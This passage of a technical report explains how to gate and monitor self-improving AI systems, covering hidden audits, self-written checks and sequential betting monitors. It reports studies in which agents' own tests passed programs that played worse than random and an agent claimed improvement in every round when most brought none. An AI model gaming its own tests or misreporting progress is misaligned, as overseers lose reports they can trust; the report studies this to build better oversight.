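With 10,000 cases and β = 5%, a series of 30 tests raises the margin from 1.2 points to 3.4. If the training program receives the exact number of correct answers each time, the margin for the series is nearly 12 points. These are worst-case figures, and ordinary development will probably overfit much less, but they show why the gate should report as little as possible to the training program.

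The same work proposes a "reusable holdout", in which the developer can query the test set (the holdout) only through a program. The program compares the model's score on the test set with its score on the training data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added. The threshold is also slightly random, so the developer learns little about individual test cases. However, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the number of test cases.

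Wang and colleagues used a simpler arrangement. Their editing model could read everything about the 110 training tasks, but for the 50 validation tasks it saw only the accuracy, the frequency of code errors, and the identification numbers of the tasks it had fixed or broken. The researchers used the validation tasks to choose the best version, then tested that version on 108 other tasks that had not been used for editing or selection.

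The support company could do something similar by keeping the test cases out of the training data, replacing some of them each week, and reserving a second set for a monthly test. The training program should not have access to the monthly results. If the nightly score has risen but the monthly score has not, the nightly cases are probably no longer a reliable test, and the company should replace them all.

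## Why a system's own tests miss its failures

A system that rewrites its own code can also write the tests for that code and the checks that run after release. The support company might welcome this, because its staff need more than 20 hours to prepare 620 test cases by hand. But the company would then rely on the system to report its own failures, including those caused by changes nobody foresaw.

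### Programs that run without their author

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested this with agents that write programs. The agent runs its program, studies what went wrong, revises the code and keeps a new version only if it performs the task better. After release, the program runs without calling a language model at each step, and the agent returns only if an alarm triggers it.

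The programs worked in five domains. They played three games: Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers; Kangaroo, another arcade game; and Craftax, a survival game. They also adjusted the number of servers behind a simulated online service (autoscaling) and compiled a daily report in AppWorld, a simulated set of email, payment and music services. Agents built on seven models took part, but most of the results come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

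In some program formats, the agent had to list the conditions its rules relied on and add a check for each. At every step, each check returns "confirmed", "contradicted" or "none". The program raises an alarm once a check has returned "contradicted" at least three times and more often than "confirmed". In AppWorld, one contradiction is enough.

Cao and colleagues then froze the programs and changed the environment. In one change, divers swim away from the submarine, and in another, the payment service swaps the sender and the receiver. Separate AI sessions that had not seen the programs wrote nearly all the changes, and the researchers kept a change only if the task remained possible. Each program ran for ten episodes or days. It counted as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance. Its checks counted as missing the failure if they raised an alarm in fewer than five of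 the ten episodes or days.

Two other detectors read the same records. An outcome rule raises an alarm when the number of successes, such as rescues, falls below half of the program's normal average. A general monitor learns the usual ranges of many simple statistics from 20 normal runs, such as how often each kind of object moves, and raises an alarm when a statistic leaves its range. These are the results for Codex's programs:

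| Domain | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule | Missed by the general monitor | General monitor's alarms on changed programs that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

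The outcome rule almost repeats the definition of failure, so its low miss rates are no surprise. The agents' checks did much worse than this simple rule, which is more surprising. The rule is not available in AppWorld, because a program there gets no information about whether its report is correct. The general monitor reacts to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. In Craftax it raised alarms on 68% of unchanged days, so catching all eight failures there is weak evidence that it works.

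In Seaquest, the agents' checks missed 52% of failures but also raised false alarms in 21% of unchanged episodes, so they were not simply too cautious. Raising an alarm at the first contradiction, regardless of the number of confirmations, would have cut the misses to 11% but raised false alarms in 79% of unchanged episodes. Other models did no better. Programs written by six of them missed 65% of failures in autoscaling, and programs written by three open models (models whose weights anyone can download) missed 82% in AppWorld.

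These percentages are less certain than the number of failures suggests, because a few changes caused most of the failures. Among all the Seaquest programs, with or without checks, five of the 25 changes caused 187 of the 295 failures. Cao and colleagues pooled the programs from all models and calculated 95% intervals that allow for the small number of changes. The intervals for the miss rate are 40% to 83% in Seaquest, 8% to 100% in Kangaroo, 44% to 83% in autoscaling and 73% to 93% in AppWorld, the only one entirely above 50%.

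The AppWorld result also had a weakness, because the researchers chose its definition of failure after seeing that the two they had registered in advance produced too few failures. Under the new definition, a day fails unless the whole report is correct. The researchers then registered this definition and repeated the study with 16 new Codex programs, whose checks missed 95% of 112 failures. The original result is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the late choice.

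### The same agents could repair the failures

The researchers also called the agent back for every failure, without telling it what had changed. Codex repaired 69 of the 77 failures that had raised no alarm in Seaquest, all 37 in autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These figures include programs that had no checks. In Seaquest, the repairs raised performance from 5% to 81% of the original level.

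The Seaquest repairs used a separate set of changes, three of which caused 102 of the 107 failures. Of the 107 failures, 64% were both unreported and repairable. The researchers had left out one change because no program could complete the task under it. If that change had added 40 failures that Codex could not repair, the share would have been 47%.

Codex could recognise the failures as well. Given unlabelled records from Seaquest, it reported a change in all 120 failing episodes and in none of the 80 unchanged ones. Two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, were worse at both tasks. Most of their repairs in autoscaling failed, so only about a tenth of their failures there were both unreported and repairable. A better alarm would therefore have helped them much less than it would have helped Codex.

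### Correct checks that never apply

One of Codex's Seaquest programs checked that the number of divers on board rose whenever the submarine reached a diver. This rule still held after the researchers made the divers swim away, but the submarine never reached a diver again, so the check neither passed nor failed. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, and the program raised no alarm in ten episodes.

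The support company's refund rule has the same gap, since a system that refuses every refund never breaks it.

To find out whether narrow checks were the main cause, Cao and colleagues kept the programs unchanged and added checks on other statistics in the records. They first chose statistics that had revealed the same change in other programs. Misses fell from 52% to 4% in Seaquest, from 65% to 4% in autoscaling and from 48% to 20% in Kangaroo. Adding the same number of unrelated statistics made almost no difference. But 32 statistics chosen at random worked about as well as the informative ones, leaving 4%, 4% and 15% of failures missed. The records therefore contained plenty of evidence that the agents' checks did not use.

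The checks' verdicts contained some of that evidence. For the program with the diver check, confirmations fell to zero when the submarine stopped reaching divers. An alarm based on unusual numbers of contradictions missed 61% of Seaquest failures and went off in 3% of unchanged episodes. When the researchers also counted confirmations, misses fell to 15% and false alarms rose to 4%. They had chosen the settings on the same data, which makes the result look better than it should. With the same settings, the method missed between 11% and 20% of failures in other sets of Codex programs, but 48% in programs by the six other models.

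### Telling the agent what the checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions did not mention that the program would later run alone. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that the game might change, nobody would be watching, and only a failed check could bring the agent back. With new Codex programs, the miss rate fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld.

All 16 of the new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a certain time, while none of the 16 written under the standard instructions did. Without these checks, the new programs would have missed 70% of their failures, so the improvement came almost entirely from monitoring progress. The new programs also raised more false alarms, in 10% of unchanged episodes, up from 6%.

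In AppWorld, where the program cannot observe whether it succeeded, Codex compared the results of different ways of getting the same information. For example, a filtered list should match the result of fetching the full list and then filtering it. The support system could similarly compare the refund period in its answers with the one in the company's records.

The added paragraph stated a purpose, but it also told the agent to write checks that would fail whenever the program could no longer do its task, for any reason. The experiment cannot show which part mattered. The zero misses in AppWorld also came from only eight changes, so the true miss rate could be as high as 37%.

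Open models still missed most failures:

| Model in AppWorld | Missed under the standard instructions | Missed with the added paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94% | 84% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 51% | 87% |
| gemma-4-31B | 86% | 100% |

Mistral's 51% is misleading because half of its programs under the standard instructions raised an alarm every day. Codex's improvement is more convincing because the researchers had predicted in writing that its checks would keep missing many failures, and reported that they were wrong.

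More elaborate help did not work better than the paragraph. Some Codex agents could also test their checks on examples of changed games, and their programs missed 17% of failures. When the researchers asked for separate monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, those monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

### What a timely alarm is worth

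Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to replay ten-day deployments in which the environment changes before day 4. The first alarm opens the only repair session, and the repaired program takes over the next day. The value of a deployment is its total success divided by what the original program would have achieved without the change. These are the average values for deployments in which the program failed:

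| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Autoscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| A monitor that the agent wrote on request | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The three good days before the change account for about 0.30 of every value. A perfect repairer responding to the program's own checks would have added only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in autoscaling, because it would still have had to wait for an alarm. In AppWorld, programs written with the added paragraph reached 0.90 with their own checks, the same as with a call on the day of the change. Programs written under the standard instructions reached only 0.36.

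The limit of one session exaggerates the general monitor's advantage over the program's own checks in Seaquest, because false alarms used up the session before the change in 24 of 61 deployments. If those alarms had not used up the session, the advantage would have been 0.21 instead of 0.35.

Unnecessary calls also cost money. The autoscaling tests included deployments in which the program kept working after the change. The general monitor called the agent in 83% of all these deployments, and the program's own checks called it in 42%. If each call cost as much as a day of full success is worth, the general monitor would still be ahead, by 0.81 to 0.70. It would lose its advantage only if a call cost more than 3.7 such days are worth.

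### When the agent also rewrites the tests

Codex's checks were narrow, but the scores that guided its revisions came from the tasks themselves. If an agent also writes the tests that decide whether to keep a new version, the program and the tests can share a mistake. For example, if the support system wrongly takes the refund period to be 60 days, it may write code that allows refunds for 60 days and a test that expects the same.

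*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five language models and a set of faulty programs. When a model wrote tests from the task description alone, the tests exposed about 25% of the faults. When it wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program, they exposed about 14%. The tests ran similar shares of the code in both cases, so the difference probably came from the outputs the tests expected. Both rates are low partly because the study used faults chosen to be hard to find.

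In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents edited both a game-playing program and its tests for ten rounds. A hidden evaluation measured how well the programs played under conditions such as controls that sometimes repeat the previous action. Seven models each worked on five Atari games, producing 35 final programs. All of them scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 played worse than a program making random moves. GPT-5.5's tests gave its Pong program a perfect score, although the program lost by the maximum margin of 21 points in the hidden evaluation.

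Some agents never found a good strategy, and others found one but then overwrote it. In one run, a program written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 17.6 in Breakout, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100% throughout.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, adds a hidden audit to each round:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. An audit that the agent cannot see or edit runs the incumbent and the candidate on fixed instances of the game. Their average scores are b and c.
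3. SEAL accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − δ, where δ is the larger of a fixed allowance and a set percentage of b.
4. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the candidate. After a rejection, SEAL restores both the old program and the old tests.

If the incumbent averages 20 points and the allowance is 10%, a candidate with 18 points passes and one with 17 does not. Each candidate is compared with the latest accepted version, so small losses can still add up over many rounds. Because the audit returns only pass or fail, the agent learns little that it could use to tailor its program to the audit. Restoring the tests after a rejection prevents those written for the rejected program from staying in use.

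The table gives the final Breakout scores. Each is the average of three runs with different random seeds, followed by half the difference between the best and worst scores. Random play scores 1.7 and a human reference player scores 30.5.

| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's own tests | SEAL | Same audit, with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
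| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models had a higher average with SEAL than with no gate. If the gate made no difference, that would happen on average once in 64 experiments. The size of the benefit for any one model is much less certain. For example, Doubao's average gain was 16 points, but its best and worst runs with SEAL were 52 points apart. In three other games, SEAL did better than no gate in nine of 12 comparisons and equally well in two.

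The hidden audit's share of the benefit is harder to determine, because the conditions in the table did not all have the same number of attempts at an improvement. In a smaller experiment that gave four models equal numbers of attempts, the average score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate using the agent's own tests and 15.4 with SEAL. About four-fifths of the gain appeared without any outside audit, and DeepSeek scored slightly higher with the agent's own tests than with SEAL. Much of the benefit may come from keeping a good version to return to.

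The audit can also be wrong. In one run, SEAL accepted a candidate that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the worse program stayed in use.

### A limit on self-supplied evidence

Guo and colleagues also give a limit on any gate that uses only evidence available to the agent, such as its code, tests and test results. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of this evidence when the candidate is not a regression, and P₋ the distribution when it is. The total variation distance (TV) between P₊ and P₋ is the largest difference in the probability they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution in both cases and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes the two cases.

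A gate accepts some possible sets of evidence and rejects the rest. Let E be the event that the evidence is of a kind the gate accepts. The false-rejection rate α is the chance of rejecting a candidate that is not a regression, and the false-acceptance rate β is the chance of accepting one that is. So

α = 1 − P₊(E) and β = P₋(E).

Adding them gives

α + β = 1 − [P₊(E) − P₋(E)].

The difference in brackets cannot exceed TV, because TV is the largest such difference for any event. Therefore

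α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

A gate that makes some random choices has the same limit, since its error rates are averages over gates that do not.

Suppose the support system's own tests pass 95% of good updates and 85% of regressions, and the gate uses only whether the tests passed. The total variation distance (TV) between the test results for good updates and those for regressions is then 0.10, so the false rejection and false acceptance rates must add up to at least 90%. Accepting every update that passes gives 5% false rejections and 85% false acceptances. Rejecting every update gives 100% false rejections and no false acceptances. No rule can bring both rates below 45%.

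Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, describe a small real case. Their agent edited a website to increase sign-ups, and a simulator outside the agent's control counted them. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the rounds brought none. A claim that never varies has a TV of 0, so a gate that uses only the claim can do no better than chance.

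A stronger model then acted as judge and read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the sign-up counts. It accepted 40% of the regressions and rejected 37.5% of the improvements. These rates add up to 77.5%, so the TV of its evidence must have been at least 0.225. A better judge might have made fewer errors with the same evidence, and the rates come from only 18 rounds. In another task, the files showed whether the agent had met the requirements, and the same judge accepted no useless changes. A gate that used the real sign-up counts worked nearly as well when it gave the agent only its verdict (an average final count of 110) as when it gave the numbers (113), which supports SEAL's use of a one-bit answer.

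In Cao and colleagues' version of this limit, an alarm's detection rate cannot exceed its false-alarm rate plus TV. If a program's checks find the same number of contradictions before and after the divers start to flee, TV is 0 for any alarm based on contradictions alone. Confirmations do change, so including them raises TV and makes a better alarm possible.

### Checks that cover too little and tests that lose track of the goal

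The bound applies to a given set of evidence, and an agent can sometimes collect better evidence. Codex did this when it added progress checks in Seaquest and cross-checks in AppWorld. Its earlier checks were mostly correct but covered too little, so adding checks was enough to catch most of the failures.

The tests in Guo and colleagues' study had a different fault. They often measured performance under conditions unlike those of the hidden evaluation, and they changed along with the program. Making them stricter did not solve this, since a harder test can still measure the wrong thing. One rule let the agent change its tests only to strengthen them, and another required each program to beat a trivial opponent strategy on those tests. Under each rule, four of the six models did worse on average in Breakout than with no gate.

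The support company could therefore explain to the system what its checks are for and let it write them, but the system should not have access to the cases the company uses to decide on an update. The company will have to revise those cases as products and rules change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a design in which the tests evolve along with the agents, but a new test is used only after it has been compared with independent correct answers.

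When tests change, a higher score may mean only that they have become easier. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping old versions of both the system and the tests and scoring them against each other. Suppose the support system scored 92% last month and scores 95% now, on a revised test. Running both versions on both tests might give this result:

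| | Old test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's system | 92% | 96% |
| Current system | 91% | 95% |

The revised test adds four points to either system's score, and the current system is one point worse than last month's on both tests.

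## Monitoring live performance when outcomes can be checked

A gate tests a candidate on cases the company chose beforehand. After release, customers bring new cases, and staff can still check some of the answers, for example by comparing an answer about a refund with the company's records. Suppose staff grade 100 randomly chosen answers a day as right or wrong. The support system normally gets 8% wrong, and the company wants an alarm if the error rate rises above 10%.

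### Why repeated tests give false alarms

The company could test each day's 100 grades separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

Testing all the grades collected so far, instead of only the latest 100, doesn't solve this if the company repeats the test every day. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a process with a known average and recalculated an ordinary lower limit for that average after each new result. At any sample size chosen in advance, the limit was above the true average about 10% of the time, as intended, but the chance that this had happened at least once soon rose above 10%.

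The company could divide the 5% among the tests, which leaves 0.17% for each of 30 days. If monitoring has no end date, the allowances have to keep shrinking. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections make the test less sensitive than one based on betting.

### Betting against the claim

One monitor tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim "the error rate is at most 10%". The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Each wrong answer from the AI system doubles the wealth, and each correct answer multiplies it by 8/9. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

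If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 8/9 = 1,

so the gambler has no expected gain or loss. With a lower error rate, the gambler loses on average. The expected wealth therefore never exceeds 1 while the claim is true.

This limits the chance of a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. Suppose the gambler stops betting once their wealth reaches 20, and let p be the chance that this has happened by the nth case. The expected wealth is then at least 20p but cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20, or 5%. Since n can be any number, staff may check the wealth after every grade for years, and the total chance of a false alarm will still be at most 5%. This result is a form of Ville's inequality.

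The multipliers come from the error rate that the company most wants to detect. For a bet tuned to an error rate q, they are

q / 0.10 for a wrong answer and (1 − q) / 0.90 for a correct one.

A bet tuned to 20% has the multipliers 2 and 8/9. If the true rate is r and the multipliers are a and b, the alarm takes on average about

ln 20 / [r ln a + (1 − r) ln b]

graded cases, provided the bottom of the fraction is positive. At a true rate of 20%, that is 2.996 / 0.0444, or about 68 cases. At 12%, the wealth tends to shrink, and this bet has at most about a one in five chance of ever raising an alarm. A bet tuned to 12%, with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.978, would detect the smaller rise after about 1,425 cases. With 100 grades a day, the larger rise takes less than a day to detect and the smaller one takes two weeks.

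The gambler can also put half the initial wealth on each bet. The total reaches 20 when either bet has multiplied its share by 40, if not earlier:

| True error rate | Bet tuned to 20% | Bet tuned to 12% | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68 cases | 162 cases | 83 cases |
| 15% | 777 cases | 363 cases | 447 cases |
| 12% | Usually no alarm | 1,425 cases | 1,755 cases |

The middle row shows the bad update that lowered accuracy to 85%. A bet tuned to a 15% error rate would detect it after about 245 cases, or two and a half days, but the company doesn't know in advance how bad an update will be. Splitting the wealth delays detection somewhat in each row, but it avoids relying on a single bet that would usually miss the failure.

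### Failures that start late

This test can be very slow to detect a failure if the system has worked well for a long time beforehand. After 30 days at an error rate of 8%, the wealth in the bet tuned to 20% has typically fallen to about 10⁻⁶⁹. If an update then raises the error rate to 20%, the gambler has to win back those losses before the test can raise an alarm. The alarm would take about 3,640 cases, or more than five weeks, instead of 68 cases.

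The CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control, avoids this. In betting terms, the gambler returns to a wealth of 1 before the next bet whenever the wealth has fallen below 1:

new wealth = multiplier × max(previous wealth, 1).

Page's version adds scores instead of multiplying wealth. Here each error would add 0.69 to the score and each correct answer would subtract 0.12. If the total fell below zero, it would reset to zero.

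The fresh starts give the gambler unlimited attempts, so a false alarm will eventually happen. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, therefore measure false alarms by the average number of cases before the first one, and prove that this average is at least as large as the alarm threshold. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 cases, which is a few hours of grading. To guarantee an average of a year, the company would need a threshold of 36,500. Detecting a rise in the error rate to 20% would then take up to about 237 cases instead of 68. If the error rate stays at 8%, the actual interval between false alarms should be much longer than a year, because the guarantee also covers a system that is wrong 10% of the time.

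### Comparing live errors with earlier ones

A company may not have a fixed limit such as 10%, but it may know how well the system did before release. Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the increase from that earlier level. They calculate an upper limit for the original error rate from a set of graded cases, and a lower limit for the live error rate that remains valid after every new case. The alarm goes off when

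lower limit for live errors > upper limit for original errors + tolerated increase.

If each limit has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. In one simulation, 1,000 original cases gave an upper limit about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. With the same margin and a tolerance of two points, the support company would get an alarm only when the lower limit on the live error rate rose above 12.5%.

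The method tracks errors in the answers, so it ignores harmless changes in the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean pictures of handwritten digits, then showed it distorted ones and set the alarm for a ten-point rise in the error rate. Only shifting the digits within the picture consistently set off the alarm, although this distortion would probably trouble a person least. In another experiment, a program returned a set of possible labels for each photograph. All three levels of fog changed how the photographs looked, but only the thickest consistently made the sets omit the right label too often.

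They also tried conformal test martingales, whose values grow as evidence accumulates that the data no longer follow their earlier pattern. The martingales responded similarly to a slow harmless change and a slow harmful one. When the harmful change was present from the start, their values did not grow, because there was no earlier pattern to depart from.

When conditions change over time, however, the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas tracks the average error since monitoring began. If the support system spends 30 days at 8% and then rises to 15%, this average takes another 54 days to reach 12.5%, and the lower limit on the average takes even longer. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a new test can be started at every case, with an alarm raised when any test raises one, but this allows unlimited chances for a false alarm, as the CUSUM does.

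Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead bet that the current error rate exceeds a limit. Their gambler bets nothing while the average of earlier errors is below the limit, and bets more as the average rises above it. This avoids most of the losses during good periods. An average over the whole past responds slowly, so they average only the most recent cases, such as the last 50. They warn that a short window makes false alarms more likely.

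They tested this on a program that classified satellite images from five years after its training data ended. A simple running average of errors raised too many false alarms. The betting methods kept false alarms within the chosen limit but responded later. Of these methods, the adaptive bet had the shortest delays.

### Carrying evidence across updates

The support system has a new version every morning, but the company can keep the same monitor running and carry its wealth over from one version to the next. The betting argument requires only that, while the claim is true, each graded answer has at most a 10% chance of being wrong given what came before.

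Restarting every night would bring back the daily test's fault, because each restart would carry its own chance, up to 5%, of a false alarm. It would also discard useful evidence, probably before the monitor had enough to raise an alarm. A bet tuned to 15% needs about 19 errors among 100 answers for its wealth to reach 20 by the end of the day, but the bad update produces only 15 on average. Carrying the wealth forward and raising it to 1 whenever it falls below 1, as the CUSUM does, keeps the evidence of a decline and prevents a good old version's results from masking a bad new version.

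In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to image models that adjust their weights after every batch. They average the errors of whichever version was in use and compare the result with the original model's error rate. In one test, they gradually added noise to the pictures. With the adjustments, errors took longer to exceed the limit but still did, and a monitor with the correct labels was the first to detect this. Schirmer and colleagues mainly want to monitor such models without labels, which requires extra assumptions.

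As in tests before release, comparing with the original model keeps small losses from adding up, provided that staff grade by the current rules.

### Which answers staff grade, and when

All these guarantees assume that the graded answers fairly represent the rest. Suppose staff grade only conversations that the company has recorded as solved, and customers accept 60% of wrong answers. After the bad update, 8,500 customers a day get a correct answer and another 900 accept a wrong one. The error rate among solved conversations is 900 / 9,400, or 9.6%, but the rate among all conversations is 15%. A monitor with a limit of 10% would probably never raise an alarm, however many of these conversations staff graded.

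Staff may have good reasons to grade some kinds of request more often. Suppose refunds make up a tenth of requests but half of the 100 graded cases, and staff find 15 errors among the 50 refund answers and 3 among the other 50. The raw error rate is 18%. Giving each group its real share of requests results in

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 6% = 8.4%.

The company needs to know how likely it was to select each answer, or it cannot make this correction.

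Late grades cause a similar problem if the company learns of mistakes sooner than it can confirm correct answers. A customer might report a wrong refund within a day, while the company treats an answer as correct only after 14 days without a complaint. If the monitor uses grades as they arrive, the first ones will all be errors. Five errors in a row raise the wealth in the bet tuned to 20% from 1 to 32, so even a healthy system will soon cause a false alarm. The company should wait until every selected answer from a given day is due for a grade, then enter that day's results together.

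This removes the bias but not the delay. The bad update takes two and a half days to detect with immediate grades and about 16 and a half days if each grade takes two weeks. At 700 extra wrong answers a day, the system gives about 11,500 of them before the alarm instead of 1,700. By then the company has released 16 more versions, so each grade must stay linked to the version that gave the answer.

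The company could speed up detection by grading more answers when it suspects trouble. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Yanze Cao, 2026) studies a monitor that switches on intensive grading when the inputs look unusual. Suppose a small system gets 100 requests a day and staff normally grade one of them. If the system fails just after that grade, staff learn nothing for almost a day. Cao proves that no rule based only on past grades can avoid such a wait in the worst case. If the failure comes with a change in the inputs, the unusual inputs can trigger grading sooner.

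Cao still bases the alarm on grades alone. The inputs to an income-prediction model built on Californian data changed in similar ways in Washington, DC, and South Dakota. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. With Cao's method, a lasting harmless change can also mean that nearly every answer needs grading. For the support system, that would be up to 10,000 answers a day, or more than 330 hours of work at two minutes each.

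### Small groups inside the average

Suppose an update raises the error rate for one product from 8% to 60%, and the product accounts for 2% of requests. The overall error rate rises only from 8% to about 9%, so a monitor with a limit of 10% would not raise an alarm. If the company bets separately on this product, the bet tuned to 20% needs about eight graded cases to raise an alarm. The usual sample includes two a day, so the alarm takes about four days. Detecting a rise to 20% would take more than a month, unless staff graded a larger share of the product's requests.

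Running many monitors creates another repeated-testing problem. Timans and colleagues point out that the false-alarm guarantee applies to each monitor over time, not to all of them together. If 50 products each have an independent monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 92%.

The company can restore the overall limit of 5% by raising each product's alarm threshold from 20 to 1,000. Because wealth grows by multiplication, the product with 60% errors would need only about 19 cases to raise an alarm, instead of eight. The company can instead average the wealth of all 50 bets and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. One badly damaged product would still need wealth of about 1,000 to raise the alarm on its own, but several moderately damaged ones could together raise it sooner.

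### Shadow and partial releases

So far, every customer has received the new version while staff collected evidence. In a shadow release, the new version receives copies of live requests, but customers see only the existing version's answers. Staff can then compare both versions on the same requests, as in a test before release, but with questions customers are asking now.

This comparison can also use a bet, here against the claim that breakages are no more common than fixes. Each breakage multiplies the wealth by 1.5, each fix multiplies it by 0.5, and cases where both versions are right or both are wrong leave it unchanged. If the update breaks 3% of answers and fixes 1%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 23 disagreements, or roughly 570 requests. Staff needn't grade identical answers, since both must be right or both wrong.

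A shadow release cannot show how customers would respond to the candidate. If the candidate's first answer is confusing, the customer's next message in the log is still a reply to the incumbent. The company must also prevent the candidate from acting on the copied requests, or a customer might receive two refunds.

In a partial release, or canary release, a small random group of customers gets answers from the candidate. If the group makes up 5% of traffic and the candidate gets 15% of its answers wrong, customers receive 35 extra wrong answers a day instead of 700. With 100 grades a day from this group and a bet tuned to 15%, the alarm goes off after about 86 extra wrong answers, compared with 1,700 after a full release. The company should assign each customer, rather than each message, to a version so that conversations don't switch between versions.

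Two and a half days is too long for a system that updates every night, and detecting a rise to 12% takes two weeks. The company would have to release updates less often, grade more answers or accept that small regressions will reach everyone. A 5% group also contains few requests about rare products. Anthropic tested changes on small groups first, but the faults of August 2025 still reached its customers.

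### Checking decisions in the background

Sometimes a slower program can provide the outcome. *Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) describes VAI, a framework for systems that have to choose their settings quickly. Its example is a simulated hospital robot that escorts patients and carries equipment for a doctor. A fast model predicts whether the mission has more than a 90% chance of success. If the prediction is no, a planner searches for better settings, such as a different robot speed.

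VAI checks the planner's choice in the background while the robot continues working:

1. A detailed simulation estimates the chance of success with the chosen settings.
2. If the fast model predicted more than 90% and the simulation disagrees, VAI generates 50 similar settings.
3. The simulation estimates the chance of success for each of them.
4. VAI adds these results to the training data, retrains the fast model and puts the new version into use.

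One check took about 16 seconds on average, which is too slow for planning but acceptable in the background. The researchers ran 100 planning requests, repaired the model after failures and ran the same requests again. The success rate rose by an average of 10.9 percentage points. The way VAI chose the 50 similar settings made little difference. Random choice raised the success rate by 10.0 points, and a method that varied the most influential settings more widely raised it by 11.3.

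Reusing the same 100 requests probably makes the gain look larger than it would be on new ones, because VAI had collected training data close to the failures. The choice of cases to check is also biased, because VAI checks only settings that the planner selected. These checks can show that the fast model overestimated the selected settings, but not that it wrongly rejected better ones. Checking a random sample of rejected settings would reveal such mistakes.

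The results also depend on the simulation, which Benecchi and colleagues assume is accurate enough to serve as ground truth. If real patients walk more slowly than simulated ones, VAI will train the fast model to repeat the simulation's error. VAI also doesn't test the retrained model on settings that the old one judged correctly, so fixing errors in one area could introduce errors in another. The background check would find these new errors only if the planner later chose one of the affected settings.

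## Monitoring live performance when outcomes are unknown

The support company cannot grade some answers because nobody yet knows the right one. If a customer asks whether the warranty covers a cracked screen, the company may find out only months later, when the manufacturer settles the claim. Until then, a monitor can use only the requests, the answers and the model's confidence. To judge accuracy from these, the company has to assume something about how they relate to correct answers, and a failure that breaks that assumption can stay silent.

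### Comparing inputs and outputs

The simplest monitors check whether recent data still look like older data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one number at a time, such as the length of a message. If F(z) is the share of old messages with at most z words and G(z) is the share of new ones, the test uses the largest gap between them:

Z = max |F(z) − G(z)|.

With 1,000 messages in each set, chance alone produces a gap above 0.061 5% of the time. If 40% of last year's messages had at most 50 words and 55% of this week's do, the gap is at least 0.15 and the test raises an alarm. A company that tests 32 features can divide the 5% among them, which raises the required gap to about 0.085.

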